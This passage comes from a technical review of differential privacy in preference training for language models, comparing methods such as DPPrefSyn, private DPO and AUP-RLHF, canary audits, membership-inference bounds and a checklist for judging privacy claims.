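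Gao and Yang argue that DPPrefSyn's advantage over private training on real pairs doesn't come only from better answers or prompts. In their controls with Pythia on OpenAssistant, DPPrefSyn won 11.9% of comparisons and private training won 6.1%. When private training used answers from the same Llama model as DPPrefSyn, its win rate rose to 9.5%. When DPPrefSyn used the OpenAssistant prompts, its win rate fell to 10.4%. With both changes, the gap shrank from 5.7 points to 0.9, about as much as results varied between training runs.

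The reported experiments lack the most important control, which is to train on the public model's answers without any private data. A developer could select the preferred answers at random or with a public reward model. If the resulting model also won about 56% on HH-RLHF, the private records would have contributed nothing. The six-point gain from DPO on TL;DR is better evidence that the reward model learned something useful, but a public reward model might have produced the same gain.

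### Preferences that depend on the topic

The public prompts don't have to match the private ones closely. For the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, Gao and Yang used BBC news articles as public prompts, and the method still worked. They argue that a person's underlying preferences stay the same across prompts.

That is plausible for tone or length, but less so for preferences about a particular subject. The woman preferred an answer that mentioned ending the pregnancy, but if none of the public prompts concern pregnancy, no synthetic pair will show that preference. DPPrefSyn also picks a cluster without considering the prompt, so a reward learned mostly from medical questions may be used to score recipes.

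A linear reward can't favour more detail about medicines and less about recipes unless the embedding already has features that combine detail with topic. Gao and Yang found that a linear reward predicted 66% of choices in HH-RLHF, compared with 62% for a fully trained GPT-2 reward model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this doesn't show how much accuracy a linear reward loses against a current model.

The published samples suggest that the reward model can miss factual errors. For a prompt about why 4/16 equals 1/4, the synthetic chosen answer includes the false claim that "the numerator (4) is equal to 1/4". The rejected answer states only that one can compare numerators and denominators. The reward model may have scored the chosen answer higher because it was longer and looked more complete.

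### Whether small groups' preferences survive

Any guarantee that protects individuals also limits what a model can learn from very small groups. At ε = 0.1 per record, ten people who give one label each can together influence the result no more than one person could at ε = 1. Cho and Sun's method also learns a single reward for everyone, and they leave mixed preferences to future work.

DPPrefSyn is meant to capture different preferences, but it discards any cluster with less than a ninth of the records. On HH-RLHF, this means a group needs about 17,900 pairs to get its own reward. A smaller group either loses its cluster or shares one with people who have different preferences.

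The clusters may not correspond to groups of people. When two people disagree about a pair, their vectors point in opposite directions. If everyone picks long answers over short ones 75% of the time, the method could find a 25% cluster that prefers short answers, although no such group exists. Gao and Yang tested the clusters on simulated choices by primary school pupils and PhD students. One cluster was 93% pupils and the other was 96% PhD students. But the two simulated groups wanted opposite kinds of answer, so the clusters may have separated the choices rather than the people. The test also used no privacy noise and included no small group.

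Even a group that keeps its cluster can be poorly served by the final policy. Suppose 80% of the synthetic pairs favour brief answers and 20% favour detailed ones. If DPO with β = 0.1 fitted these proportions exactly, the gap between the log-ratios would be $(\log 4)/0.1 \approx 13.9$, making detailed answers about a million times less likely, relative to brief ones, than in the reference model. Real training usually stops well before that, but it still produces one policy for everyone. To serve both groups, a developer would need to train separate policies or let users choose a reward.

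AUP-RLHF, the user-level method of Zhang, Lei and colleagues, leaves out people whose average gradients are unusual, which can exclude a minority entirely. At each step, it drops anyone whose gradient is close to those of fewer than half the users in the batch, and it stops training if fewer than about 80% of all pairs of users are close. If a batch contains two groups, each with similar gradients but far from the other, and the minority is a fraction $q$ of the users, the share of close pairs is $(1-q)^2+q^2$, which falls to 80% at $q\approx 11\%$. Training therefore stops if the minority is larger than about 11% of the batch, and otherwise its members are all dropped and have no influence on the update.

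### How optimization amplifies errors

The answer with the highest reward also tends to be the one whose reward is most overestimated. If 32 answers are equally good and the errors in their rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest reward is too high by 2.1 on average. With the same errors and five equally good answers, as in DPPrefSyn, the highest and lowest scores differ by 2.3 on average. The 0.5 threshold would therefore keep most of these pairs, even though neither answer is better.

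Best-of-N limits the damage, since with 32 candidates it can make any answer at most 32 times as likely as it was under the public model. A policy trained with PPO or DPO can move much further, depending on the KL penalty. Cho and Sun measured this on simulated data with seven features at ε = 1. The table shows how much better or worse the policy did than the reference model on the objective with the KL penalty:

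| KL penalty (β) | Change with 100 pairs | Change with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.032 |
| 1 | −0.096 | +0.064 |
| 0.5 | −0.135 | +0.116 |

Weakening the penalty increased the gains from an accurate reward and the losses from an inaccurate one. With 100 pairs, 80% to 97% of the policies were worse than the reference model. Private DPO did better with 100 pairs at β = 0.5, gaining 0.013 on average. But at β = 2, every policy it produced was worse than the reference model, even with 1,000 pairs.

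The same danger exists for language models. Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using a private reward model learned from 1,800 users with 50 labels each. At ε = 3, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Gemma-2-2B policy to the SFT model only 39% of the time, so training on the private reward had made the summaries worse. At ε = 8, GPT-4 preferred the policy 63% of the time.

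Wu, Thareja and colleagues tried to limit this problem with pessimism, lowering the reward for answers the reward model is uncertain about. After PPO, the win rate was 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2, compared with 53.8% for the SFT model. With 2,313 test pairs, only the result at ε = 2 is clearly better than SFT. They didn't run PPO without pessimism, so the experiment doesn't show whether pessimism helped.

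A developer should therefore compare the final policy with the model it started from, and keep the earlier model if the policy is no better. Making this comparison on public prompts uses no privacy budget.

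## Choosing a privacy budget and measuring its cost

All of the private methods require the developer to choose ε. To choose well, the developer needs to know how successful an attack could still be at a given ε and how much worse the model becomes. The limit on an attack's success follows from the definition of differential privacy. The loss in model quality is harder to determine, because its apparent size depends heavily on what the private model is compared with.

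### From ε to attack success

As explained earlier, differential privacy limits the true positive rate (TPR) of any membership test at a given false positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

If δ is negligible, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members at ε = 1 and 5.5% at ε = 4. At ε = 8, the guarantee puts almost no limit on the share of members the attack could find.

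A developer can use the same formula to choose a budget. If it will tolerate an attack that finds 1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, it needs an ε of at most $\log 10 = 2.3$. That budget should cover all the records from one person. If the woman who asked about lithium contributed five records, each could have an ε of only 0.46 under simple composition.

Researchers often choose ε by convention. Zhao and colleagues chose ε = 8 because papers on private fine-tuning commonly report it, and Wu and colleagues describe ε = 4 as common. Using the same value makes papers easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the protection is adequate. A lower ε may also reduce performance only slightly. In Zhao and colleagues' maths experiment, the noise level for ε = 1 lowered scores by at most 1.2 percentage points compared with ε = 8, so a developer should try a small budget before accepting a large one.

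### Working backwards from an attack

An observed attack also implies a minimum ε:

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\log\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* reports that, across all prompts, the highest TPR in its main experiments was 15% at an FPR of 0.1%, on a model trained without privacy. The TPR was 150 times the FPR, so the effective ε was at least about 5. If those rates were exact, they would disprove a claim that this training satisfied ε = 3.

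The rates were only estimates, because the experiment had just 508 prompts. If half of them were non-members, then even with no false positives among those 254, the true FPR could be as high as 1.4% and the true TPR as low as 11%. With 95% confidence, the result would then show only that ε is at least about 2.

The number of non-members limits the ε that any such test can establish. If a test raises no false alarms among $n$ non-members, the true FPR could still be about $3/n$, so the test can't establish an ε above about $\log(n/3)$, even if it finds every member. With 500 non-members, the limit is 5.1. To disprove a false claim of ε = 8, an auditor would need about 9,000 non-members and a nearly perfect attack.

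### Canary audits

An auditor can run this test by inventing records, called canaries, and tossing a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data. For preference data, a canary could be an invented medical question with two invented answers and a random label. Because canaries are included at random, those inside and outside the training data don't differ systematically in topic or date.

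Suppose 500 of 1,000 canaries go into training, and a membership test flags 60 of them and 5 of the others. The TPR is 12% and the FPR is 1%, so the estimated minimum is $\log 12 = 2.5$. Allowing for sampling error lowers it to about 1.4. This would disprove a claim of ε = 1, but it is consistent with ε = 4 and also with no protection at all. (The calculation treats the canaries as independent. They all influence the same model, so a rigorous audit of a single run needs a method designed for that.)

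Zhao and colleagues tried a canary audit on a run with a claimed ε of 5.04. They put 532 of their 1,000 canaries in the training data and left out the rest. The audit returned a minimum ε of zero, and they rightly draw no conclusion from it about the true privacy loss. The run used each included canary only 1.8 times on average, and 16% were expected never to be used. By the calculation above, even an attack that found every canary the run used, with no false alarms, would have given a minimum of about 4.9, so the audit could not have contradicted the claimed 5.04.

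Passing a canary audit doesn't prove that a privacy guarantee holds. The auditor has tried one attack on one set of invented records, and a better attack might succeed. Real records from people with unusual preferences may leave clearer traces than the canaries. If each canary appears only once, the audit also doesn't test how well someone who contributed fifty conversations is protected.

The privacy guarantee has to come from a proof and from software that implements it correctly. Zhao and colleagues provide more useful evidence by testing their software. They changed all the rewards for one prompt and confirmed that another prompt's gradient stayed identical, as their proof requires. They also recalculated a published privacy budget of 3.77 and got 3.7697.

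### How the baseline changes the apparent cost

A common way to express the cost of privacy is the share of the non-private improvement that private training keeps:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\text{private score}-\text{its baseline}}{\text{non-private score}-\text{its baseline}}.$$

The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. The table applies both obvious choices to Wu and colleagues' rewards for summaries of Reddit posts:

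| Model | ε | Share kept, measured from the pretrained model | Share kept, measured from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 43% | 20% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4 | 49% | 25% |
| GPT-2 Large | 4 | 72% | 57% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 30% | −12% |

In the last row, private PPO made the model worse than it was after SFT. The pipeline still seems to keep 30% of the gain when measured from the pretrained model, because all of the improvement came from SFT. The SFT model is therefore the better baseline for deciding whether private preference training is worthwhile.

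The non-private score can be just as uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report that private reinforcement learning kept 85% of the non-private gain on MATH and 90% on GSM8K, another set of maths problems. The non-private gain on MATH was only 2.96 points and came from a single run. Later checkpoints of that run scored between 51.4% and 52.7%, so using a different checkpoint for the comparison could move the MATH figure from 85% to anywhere between 71% and 113%.

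The measured effect of privacy also depends on how answers are scored. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, private training kept 45% of the gain from non-private training when the scorer accepted answers in any clear format. Under the strict scorer, the share was 79% for the same models, because both kinds of training taught the required format. The 45% figure better measures how much privacy reduced the gain in correct answers.

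### Comparing the methods

The next table compares the main methods. It omits the DP-AdamW results because their privacy accounting is in doubt and their scores are strangely regular. For accuracy on preference pairs, the gain is the amount above 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

| Method | Privacy unit | ε | Model | Measure | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private RLHF (Wu and colleagues) | One record | 4 | GPT-2 Large | Reward, from SFT | 57% |
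| DPO with DP-SGD (Jiang and colleagues) | One record | 16 | Qwen2.5-3B | Pair accuracy | 36% |
| Private training on real pairs (Gao and Yang) | One record | 2 | Pythia-2.8B | Judged wins on HH-RLHF, from the untrained model | 94% |
| DPPrefSyn (Gao and Yang) | One record | 2 | Pythia-2.8B | Judged wins on HH-RLHF, from the untrained model | 167% |
| Private linear reward (Cho and Sun) | One record | 0.5 to 2 | Gemma-2B | Pair accuracy | Unknown, no run without privacy |
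| Private GRPO (Zhao and colleagues) | One prompt | 8 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct answers on MATH, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA | 85%, 90% and 45% |
| PrivDPO (Jiang and colleagues) | One label | 1 | Qwen2.5-3B | Pair accuracy | 92% |
| PrivDPO (Jiang and colleagues) | One label | 0.5 | Qwen2.5-3B | Pair accuracy | 64% |
| DPO with the corrected loss (Chowdhury and colleagues) | One label | 0.41 | GPT-2 Large | Sentiment of film reviews | About 100% |
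| AUP-RLHF (Zhang, Lei and colleagues) | All labels from one person | 3 | Gemma-2-2B | Judged wins against SFT | None, worse than SFT |

The training recipe and the choice of measure often affect the reported result more than ε does. Two of the rows show private training on real pairs with guarantees for whole records. One kept 94% of the gain at ε = 2, while the other kept only 36% at ε = 16, even though the larger budget allows far less noise. The first figure includes the gain from SFT, and the second comes from a recipe with small batches and noise on every weight. A stronger public model wrote the training answers for DPPrefSyn, so its 167% is not evidence that privacy improved the model.

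Rows with different privacy units can't be ranked by ε, because ε = 1 limits different things for a label than for a record. A developer could flip labels at random, publish the entire dataset, including the full lithium question, and still satisfy the label guarantee. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* gives a similar example, in which a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area describes having early-onset Parkinson's disease. Those details could identify the person without a name, and label privacy wouldn't protect them at any ε.

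At the same ε, a guarantee for the whole record doesn't always protect the label better than a guarantee for the label alone. Zhao and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if one has an extra record. Under that definition, reversing a label amounts to removing one record and adding another, so ε = 1 for the record guarantees only ε = 2 for the label. If neighbours are instead datasets that differ by the replacement of one record, ε = 1 for the record also gives ε = 1 for the label, leaving δ aside.

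PrivDPO's 92% and private RLHF's 57% therefore reflect the effects of different privacy protections on model performance. The developer should first decide what information to keep secret, then compare only the methods that protect it.

### What the stated ε leaves out

A stated ε usually leaves out the privacy loss from trial runs. Zhao and colleagues tried four learning rates for each of their private SFT recipes, using the same private prompts each time. Under simple composition, four trials and a final run at ε = 8 each would total ε = 40.

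That total probably exaggerates the danger, because the trial models stay private and a choice among four learning rates can reveal at most two bits about the whole dataset. But a developer who makes the choice using runs without noise can lose the formal guarantee, because a single record could change the choice. Zhao and colleagues, for example, chose the number of updates for GSM8K from an earlier run without privacy.

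Tuning on public data or using settings from earlier work avoids the problem. Jiang and colleagues used the original DPO recipe, so their label budgets don't leave out any privacy loss from tuning. However, the untuned settings may have put some of the methods they compared at a disadvantage.

Developers should also calculate their budgets with the same accounting method before comparing them. For one of Zhao and colleagues' training configurations, a newer method gives ε = 8.0 and an older one gives 9.8.

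### Reward scores, judged answers and harmlessness

Training metrics can overstate how much privacy reduces answer quality for users. At ε = 0.5, Qwen2.5-3B trained with PrivDPO reached only 39% of the reward margin that ordinary DPO achieved on HH-RLHF. But GPT-4.1 chose the private model's answers over the ordinary DPO model's in 48.7% of comparisons, which is almost even.

Pair accuracy can also rank methods differently than answer quality does. At ε = 0.5, randomized response had higher accuracy than Duchi's mechanism on Qwen2.5-3B (58.6% against 56.9%) and Llama3.2-3B (59.0% against 56.6%). But in the judged comparisons on both models, PrivDPO beat randomized response by more than it beat Duchi's mechanism, so Duchi's mechanism probably produced better answers.

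This may be because the reward margins were about twice as large with Duchi's mechanism, so training had probably changed those models' outputs more. Models trained with randomized response ranked slightly more pairs correctly but stayed closer to their starting point.

Word overlap with reference summaries is even less useful here. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 Large's ROUGE-L score fell during PPO both with privacy (from 15.1 to 13.9 at ε = 4) and without (from 15.5 to 14.6). They expected this because the people who wrote the reference summaries were not the people whose preferences trained the reward model. The best evidence on quality is a blind comparison of the private model's complete answers with those of the SFT model and a well-tuned non-private model.

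A model can still become less safe without its overall win rate showing it. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge helpfulness and harmlessness together on HH-RLHF, so a more helpful model could win while handling dangerous requests worse. Privacy noise might well affect those requests more, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a small number of records, and some dangers appear in only a few. A developer should test harmful requests separately and check whether the private model refuses too many harmless ones.

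### Cheaper measures without a guarantee

Some developers will want to reduce leakage without the drawbacks of differential privacy. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues tested one such measure, Privacy-Pressure Preference Mixing (P3M). It adds the synthetic pairs mentioned earlier to ordinary DPO data. In each pair, the chosen response withholds an invented identifier and the rejected one reveals it.

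They started with 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF and added 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs. To measure memorization, they gave the model the beginning of each identifier and recorded the average log-probability per token of the rest:

| Privacy pairs added | Gemma 3 270M, identifier score | Gemma 3 270M, harmlessness accuracy | Gemma 2 2B, identifier score | Gemma 2 2B, harmlessness accuracy |
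|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | 46.1% | −7.3 | 44.4% |
| 269 | −9.5 | 44.1% | −11.8 | 43.1% |
| 538 | −9.7 | 43.6% | −12.6 | 43.1% |
| 1,076 | −10.6 | 42.7% | −31.9 | 48.9% |

The identifier scores fall because the models after the first row trained on the identifiers in rejected responses and learned not to write them. The model in the first row never trained on the identifiers, so it had not memorized them to begin with. The lower scores show that DPO can teach a model to avoid certain text, but not that the model has memorized less of anyone's real data.

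A score of −31.9 is also far below the score of about −12.5 that would come from picking tokens at random from Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. If a model avoided particular identifiers this strongly and similar new ones less, an attacker could tell which identifiers were in the training data. Yang and colleagues didn't test new identifiers, but their membership test on the privacy pairs was close to chance, which suggests the model learned to avoid the identifiers' general format.

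The evidence that P3M protects the real pairs is weak. With the most privacy pairs, the overall AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.60, but it stayed at 0.81 for each kind of real pair. Smaller additions lowered the AUROC for real pairs, to between 0.66 and 0.68 with 269 privacy pairs and between 0.74 and 0.77 with 538. If the added pairs were protecting the real ones, adding more should have lowered the AUROC for real pairs further, but it rose instead. Each test had so few records that these differences could be chance.

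P3M also changes how many real pairs the model trains on. Every model trained for 100 steps, so with 1,076 privacy pairs in a pool of 2,076, about half the steps went to synthetic data. Yang and colleagues suggest a control that keeps the pool size fixed. A developer could more simply train on fewer real pairs, which would completely protect the people whose data is left out.

The effect on harmlessness is uncertain. Accuracy fell steadily by a total of 3.4 points in the smaller model, but in the larger one it ended higher than it began and varied widely between runs. Each test had only 150 pairs. All the accuracies were below 50%, and they came from the policy's probabilities without comparison to the reference model, so they partly reflect which responses were already more probable before DPO.

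P3M might help teach a model not to repeat phone numbers or account numbers. It wouldn't protect the lithium question, which contains no identifier, or the woman's choice between the answers. Yang and colleagues describe it as a way to study trade-offs, not as a defence.

Other simple measures also have limits. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* found that altering the model's output after generation could weaken the traces of training data in its text, while standard regularization gave little protection. Altering the output doesn't help once an attacker has the weights. Removing duplicates, leaving user messages out of the loss and training only LoRA adapters are still sensible precautions, but a developer should test them with attacks designed by someone who knows they are in place, and should not describe them as a privacy guarantee.

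### Use in production

None of the studies compared here describes a production assistant whose preference training used differential privacy. They used public datasets and mostly small open models, though Jiang and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with label privacy. The developers of VaultGemma, a model with about a billion parameters, used differential privacy in pretraining, not preference training. A company could be using private preference training without publishing the details, but a customer should not assume that an assistant has this protection unless the developer says so and provides enough information to check.

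### A checklist for judging a privacy claim

1. Find out what ε protects: a label, a record, a prompt or everything from one person. If people contributed several records, ask for the total per person.
2. Check whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding a record or by replacing one. Switching from the first definition to the second can double ε.
3. Ask for δ as well as ε. It should be well below one divided by the number of protected units.
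4. List every stage that used the private data, including SFT, the reward model, PPO's critic and the choice of the final checkpoint. The guarantee for the released model has to cover all of them.
5. For DP-SGD, get the sampling rate, noise level, number of updates and accounting method, and recalculate ε. Confirm that the software sampled its batches in the way the calculation assumes.
6. Ask how the developer chose the settings, and whether the budget includes trial runs on private data.
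7. Confirm that the random seeds, noise and label flips are secret. Anyone who can reproduce them may be able to undo the protection.
8. Multiply a realistic false positive rate by $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the result is close to or above 100%, the guarantee alone offers little reassurance about membership, and the claim depends on evidence from attacks.
9. For each attack or canary audit, ask how many non-members it used and what ε it could have detected. Look for results at a low false positive rate on the most sensitive records.
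10. Compare the private model with its SFT model, with a tuned non-private model and with one trained only on public data. Ask for judged answers and a separate test of harmlessness.
11. If the developer gives no ε, treat the measure as a precaution and judge it by the strongest attack that someone has tried against it.
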